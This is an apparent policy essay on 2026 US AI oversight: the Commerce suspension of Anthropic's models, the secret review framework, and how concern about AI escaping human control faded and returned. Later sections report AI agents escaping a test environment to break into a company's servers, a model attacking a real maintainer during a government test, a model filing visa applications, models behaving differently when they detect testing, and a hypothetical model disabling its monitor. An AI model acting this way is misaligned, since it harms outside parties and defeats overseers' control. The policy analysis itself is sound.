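On 12 June, ten days after Trump's voluntary system began, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested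 the model beforehand and approved its release.

Commerce relied on a 2018 law that lets it control exports of emerging technologies. Export controls can cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as well as shipping it abroad. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's AI rules, states that officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model and that they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality.

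Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish its order. Outsiders therefore can't fully assess the reasons for it. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and argued, in a statement quoted by LBC, that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable if the government had approved Fable 5 just days earlier, because a company that cooperates with a test needs some assurance that it can rely on the result.

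The order also hindered defence. It cut off foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a select group of American companies and agencies. On 30 June, after Fable 5 had been suspended for 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models.

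Mythos Preview and the worries it raised in April came before Executive Order 14409, and the suspension came after it, so the clash with Anthropic did not lead to the order.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and promised to work with the government on a wider release.

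The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release about two weeks later, after further tests and meetings. CAISI ran the tests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. So although Trump had formally given NIST only a consulting role, its testing centre did the practical work in the first known case. This is unsurprising because CAISI already had agreements with the companies and employed staff who knew how to test their models. But agencies were still designing the new process at the time, and they may have divided the work differently since.

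### A framework few people have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited sources who said the White House didn't plan to publish it.

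Trump's order requires the benchmark to be classified, which makes sense because a published test would be easier for developers to train for and might show attackers what to look for. But the framework isn't classified. It covers procedures, such as how a company asks for a review and how the government protects its secrets. An official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but told reporters that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

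Only participating companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the framework's details, according to an article reposted by the AI Now Institute. The article added that, judging by leaks, the framework didn't seem to address many core AI safety concerns. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Small developers could be at a disadvantage because, unlike their largest competitors, they wouldn't know the rules and couldn't plan launches around them.

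Secrecy also makes the framework harder to improve. The non-profit Protect Democracy argued that independent researchers couldn't tell whether the government tested for incidents like one in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. It had requested the framework and related records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued them on 1 September.

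The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered the dispute in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lawsuit then produced 132 pages of records, which the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus thought revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early November, the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

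### Is it licensing?

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it releases a product. Trump's officials say their framework is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order supports them. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that it amounts to licensing anyway. He thinks the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Commerce forced two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its own launch at the government's request, then waited for approval to go further. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the administration.

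Conner calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order. It went against the order's spirit, but Trump stated only that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing. He didn't forbid officials from restricting models under other laws, as Commerce did with export controls, so section 3(c) gives developers weak protection.

Lee (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writing on 29 June that the request to OpenAI had answered the question of whether the administration was singling out one company when it suspended Anthropic's model. Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, had said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic", which was already fighting the Pentagon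 over military uses of its models. The treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation, though OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what the two companies experienced in those few weeks. It is less clear whether it describes the system now, because both cases came before the framework was finished. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 went on general release within weeks, though Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 after Commerce lifted its controls. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework has made such approvals routine or replaced them with something lighter, because they have neither its text nor a list of the models reviewed since.

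Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider giving presidents temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He worries most that secret, unwritten rules let a president favour allies. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

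Three days after Trump signed the order, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Both this complaint and the seemingly opposite one before it call for replacing informal pressure with binding rules, which would limit officials as well as companies. Biden's compulsory reporting duty, for example, set requirements that companies could read, and nothing in it let the government delay a launch. Trump's voluntary system had no such duty, yet in its first month the government kept one company's models from the public and slowed the release of another's.

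### Proposals for outside checks

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed two changes that would both keep the order's voluntary structure.

Liu's first concern is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work on AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that another review would take time and resources, but thinks the centres' existing contracts and secure facilities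 would keep both manageable.

Under the proposal, the assessors would be independent of AI developers but less independent of the government. The centres Liu names work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. The centres could probably correct technical errors in the benchmark, but they would find it harder to resist a politically motivated decision about a particular company.

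She also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a regional power company could check whether it qualified for early access and challenge a refusal. This would address part of Conner's worry about favouritism without revealing anything about the classified tests. It would also give NIST a larger role than Trump gave it in June. However, neither proposal would change the trigger, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would still fall outside the process.

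## What happened to the concern about AI escaping human control?

Biological weapons stayed on the federal lists even after hacking became the trigger for reviewing models, but the danger that an AI system might escape human control appeared less consistently. Biden made it one of three defining dangers in October 2023, and Lutnick left it out of CAISI's examples in June 2025. Seven weeks later, a federal document used the word "control" again, but with a different meaning.

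### How the wording changed

| Date | Document | Wording | What officials asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Reports from developers of models that might be capable of it |
| October 2024 | NSM-25 | "system autonomy" | Voluntary tests by AISI |
| June 2025 | Commerce statement | No mention | Nothing specific |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness" | Research |
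| June 2026 | NSPM-11 | "steerable, and controllable" | Dependable AI for national security agencies |

Biden's order treated control as something people had and might lose to an AI model. The Action Plan and NSPM-11 treat it as a quality that engineers build into a product. A buyer can want that quality because it prevents accidents, without worrying that the model might escape human control.

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. Loss of control does not fit easily into security in that sense, because the threat comes from the AI system itself.

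### The Action Plan's research programme

The White House called this part of the plan "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Its main proposal is a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology. The National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department would take part, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*. The title covers three kinds of research:

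- **Interpretability** would help explain a model's answers. Researchers might find that a model identifying enemy vehicles was really responding to the shadows around them.
- **Control** limits what a system can do if it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a second program could check each action an AI agent proposes and block the dangerous ones.
- **Robustness** keeps a system working in unfamiliar conditions or when someone tries to fool it, for instance by painting a tank to look like a bus.

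The White House also wanted these subjects to be priorities in the next national plan for AI research. It proposed "AI hackathons", in which the Pentagon and other departments would invite outside experts to test AI systems.

The plan's stated reason for the programme, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, is that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. This can make it "challenging to use advanced AI in defense, national security" and other work where lives are at stake. CSET summarised the reason similarly. The concern is whether commanders can trust AI systems, rather than whether those systems might escape human control. A viewpoint article in Insurance Journal (2025) objected that the plan ignored how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make AI systems even harder to understand.

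Much of the research would be useful whatever the motive. A method for reading a model's internal workings could show why it misidentified a truck, and might also show that it was deceiving its operators. Bullock thought each of the three recommendations would probably help secure frontier models. Officials may also have had concerns they didn't write down, since military usefulness was an easy argument to make in an administration that had just dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name.

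But the motive affects what researchers measure. Researchers judging a system's reliability would mostly want its error rate on realistic missions. A model that performed well on 9,999 tasks out of 10,000 would look excellent, even if it switched off the software monitoring it during the remaining task. Someone worried about losing control would care most about that one task.

Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the programme and wanted it to include subjects that industry neglects, such as how AI agents behave when they interact. Five days after the plan came out, an article from AEI, a free-market think tank, still listed "interpretability and model behavior" among its "high-stakes gaps". The plan has a section on the subject, but research may take years to produce usable methods, and the plan did not direct CAISI to check in the meantime whether existing models might act against their operators'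 wishes.

### What "controllable" means in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to ensure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". NSPM-11 defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed".

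These definitions come closer to Biden's 2023 concern than the Action Plan does. A model that hid its actions from its monitors would not be controllable in this sense, and one that secretly pursued its own aims would not be steerable. However, the requirement covers only AI that national security agencies use, so it would not stop a company from selling the public a model that was neither controllable nor steerable.

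The same paragraph also deals with the government's control over its suppliers. Under its rule, no company may be able to disable a system that troops rely on. This protects military operations from contract disputes, but it also removes a possible safeguard. A developer that discovered its model was behaving dangerously on a military network couldn't shut it down and would have to persuade officials to do so.

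Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, partly so that AI systems would "respect the chain of command". Separately, agencies were to prioritize research on steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements", also a military reason.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets NSPM-11 and the June order on hacking as a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which the administration had placed fairly few limits on companies. That is a fair description of the policy on hacking, but the record on loss of control is mixed. NSPM-11 requires controllable systems for the government, but it also rescinded the only presidential instruction to test commercial models for autonomy.

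### Three meanings of "demonstrable"

Lutnick's statement doesn't explain why system autonomy was missing. The only clue is his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", and "demonstrable" could mean several things.

| If "demonstrable" means | Hacking | Biological weapons | AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already seen in the world by June 2025 | Included | Excluded | Mostly excluded |
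| Showable in a test | Included | Included in part | Included in part |
| Traceable to a malicious user | Included | Included | Excluded |

If Lutnick meant only dangers that people had already seen in the world, he didn't apply that standard consistently. He named biosecurity as an example, although no publicly known biological attack had depended on help from AI. Loss of control would also mostly have failed that standard in June 2025, when the evidence for it came largely from experiments.

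He might instead have meant dangers that testers can demonstrate. Testers can't release a pathogen to check a chatbot's advice, so they measure parts of the problem, such as whether a model correctly answers difficult laboratory questions. They can test parts of loss of control in a similar way, such as how long a model works without help or whether it interferes with its monitoring in a sealed-off simulation. It is harder to establish what the model would do outside the test, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested. Biology tests have a comparable weakness, since a good answer on paper doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the work. This standard would therefore leave both dangers on the list.

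"Demonstrable" doesn't normally mean traceable to a malicious user, and that reading doesn't fit the rest of Lutnick's statement, in which he also told CAISI to look for backdoors that a foreign developer might plant. The reading would fit hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but it would exclude loss of control by definition, because no user intends the harm.

Only the least natural of these meanings of "demonstrable" keeps biosecurity and removes loss of control, so the word probably doesn't explain the omission. More likely, officials preferred to work on dangers with an identifiable enemy.

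### The case for leaving it off

The argument for a short list has to be pieced together from what people said about related questions.

The most practical argument for CAISI to give autonomy less attention is that testers are scarce. CAISI had a small staff and a budget of $10 million, so anyone building a simulated escape was not testing whether models could help with pathogens. Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins argued similarly within biology that CAISI should concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. The same reasoning could justify leaving autonomy testing to AI companies or the British institute.

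Hacking is also easier to measure, because the model's attack either runs on the target or doesn't. A test of control can be harder to interpret. If an agent deletes a log file, it might be hiding what it did or just cleaning up, and a developer could easily dismiss a result that depends on the tester's judgment.

Political support may also have mattered, because Congress hadn't established the centre in law. Bullock thought both parties should support work on hacking and weapons risks. In a statement published by MacKenzie, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation. He also urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. But neither Bullock nor Carson argued for dropping autonomy. Americans for Responsible Innovation discussed research on controlling AI among the parts of the Action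 Plan that had support in both parties, which suggests the subject was less divisive than officials may have feared.

Finally, the evidence was disputed. In 2023, Scharre called the risk of AI evading human control "somewhat speculative", though he said the same of hacking and biological weapons. In 2024, Withers noted that models struggled to pursue a goal for long. On that evidence, an official could reasonably have decided in 2025 to wait.

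### The case for keeping it

The most direct criticism came from Guest and O'Brien, who objected that the Action Plan downplayed the danger of AI escaping human control. Biden's officials had evidently thought this danger worth testing for, since they included it in NSM-25.

The trouble with waiting for evidence is that it may arrive late. Imagine a model that takes a harmful action nobody asked for in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance that a test of 1,000 tasks would catch at least one case is:

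**1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%**

Testers would see nothing wrong nine times out of ten. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 harmful incidents daily. The real rate could be much lower, and many of the incidents might be trivial. But if the government required real-world evidence of this risk, which it didn't do for biological weapons, it would get that evidence only after the harm had begun.

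This calculation also shows that ordinary testing can miss the problem. That is not necessarily a reason to leave it off the list, because testers can improve their odds by creating situations in which a model has a reason to misbehave, such as a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. This takes specialist work, which would be easier to justify with an instruction from the president or a department.

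CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already give models long hacking tasks in simulated company networks. They could also use these runs to check whether a model stayed within its instructions, which would test for autonomy at little extra cost and without a separate programme. Britain, too, had removed "safety" from its institute's name but continued to research how AI might escape control, so a focus on security didn't require dropping the subject.

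### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests began to affect people and companies unconnected to those tests. The best-known case was the July break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed its review framework only weeks after "rogue agents" had broken into real companies.

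In another incident that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and its maintainer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, found that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

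When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. When the institute asked it about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. That counts against the most comforting explanation, that the model had mistaken a real person for part of a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much their behaviour had really improved.

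In a third case, an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

These incidents fall far short of an AI system that people can't shut down. The British test was also unusual because the model's safeguards were off. But by late 2026, AI agents had already acted outside their operators' control in the real world, so such behavior was "demonstrable" even in the strictest sense.

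They also happened during testing rather than after a public release. The review under Executive Order 14409 takes place just before trusted partners receive a model, so it could come too late to prevent an accident in the developer's laboratory.

### Control failures or cyber incidents?

An AI agent that breaks into a company by itself is both a control failure and a cyber incident, but federal officials had mostly prepared for cyber incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, included a working definition shared with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That definition covered incidents in which AI was the "victim or target", whereas in July OpenAI's models were the intruders.

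NSPM-11, signed three weeks after the workshop, has a similar gap in its definition of AI incident response. The definition covers "performance degradation", lost or leaked data, technical malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. An agent that skilfully breaks into the wrong company's servers doesn't obviously show "performance degradation", though officials could perhaps call the break-in a malfunction.

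The White House's August framework was also about hacking. It would probably cover most models capable of such a break-in, because a break-in would take strong hacking skills. But testing how well a model attacks when told to wouldn't show whether it might attack on its own.

The clearest change came in October, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Although the agencies labelled it "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and based it on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, its subject is control incidents, in which an AI agent acts without being told to. The definition includes breaches of measures meant "to ensure human oversight". Townsend (2026) described the subject more bluntly in the headline *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

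This wording closely resembles the "evasion of human control or oversight" in Biden's order. It is broader in that an agent could cause a control incident by openly ignoring its limits, whereas Biden's example required deception or obfuscation. But it applies only after an agent has acted, while Biden's definition also covered models that were able to evade control but had not done so.

Treating these cases as cyber incidents has advantages. Companies already have response teams who know how to isolate a computer and preserve evidence, and the agencies could publish advice quickly by adapting existing material. But these teams normally look for an outsider who has broken in, whereas an AI agent may be using passwords its operator gave it. Fixing the problem may also mean retraining the model, which most security staff don't know how to do.

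NIST officials seem to have accepted a wider definition by November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 attendees. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It also lists topics for future work, including what developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users should each be responsible for. The July incidents may have encouraged this wider view, but they can't fully explain it, because at the May workshop *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had already quoted the Action Plan's instruction to prepare for AI systems that fail.

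### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the previous week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

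On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

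That puts control beside hacking and biology on a White House list of AI risks. But the phrase might mean keeping models under human control, or it might mainly mean holding companies responsible for what their models do.

The task force's first actions suggest that it cares about both. Its first case was the Anthropic model that applied for visas, a control problem rather than an ordinary hack. Its leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid blame. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues", in Stan's summary. Companies would have to report an agent that did something harmful without hacking anyone under "other issues".

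The powers behind the warning are weaker than its wording suggests. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and it is building on a pact with AI companies that Trump has called "morally binding". Biden's 2023 order legally required companies to report the results of any tests for self-replication, which could have revealed a problem before an accident. Under the new system, officials would mostly learn about accidents after they happened.

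CAISI's written mandate hasn't changed. In late November 2026, NIST's page still didn't mention autonomy, even though the centre had helped write the guidance on control incidents a month earlier. Its other major autumn publication, the draft on uplift, isn't designed to detect a model acting by itself. The centre is therefore advising companies on what to do when an agent escapes control, but it has no specific instruction to test which models might do so.
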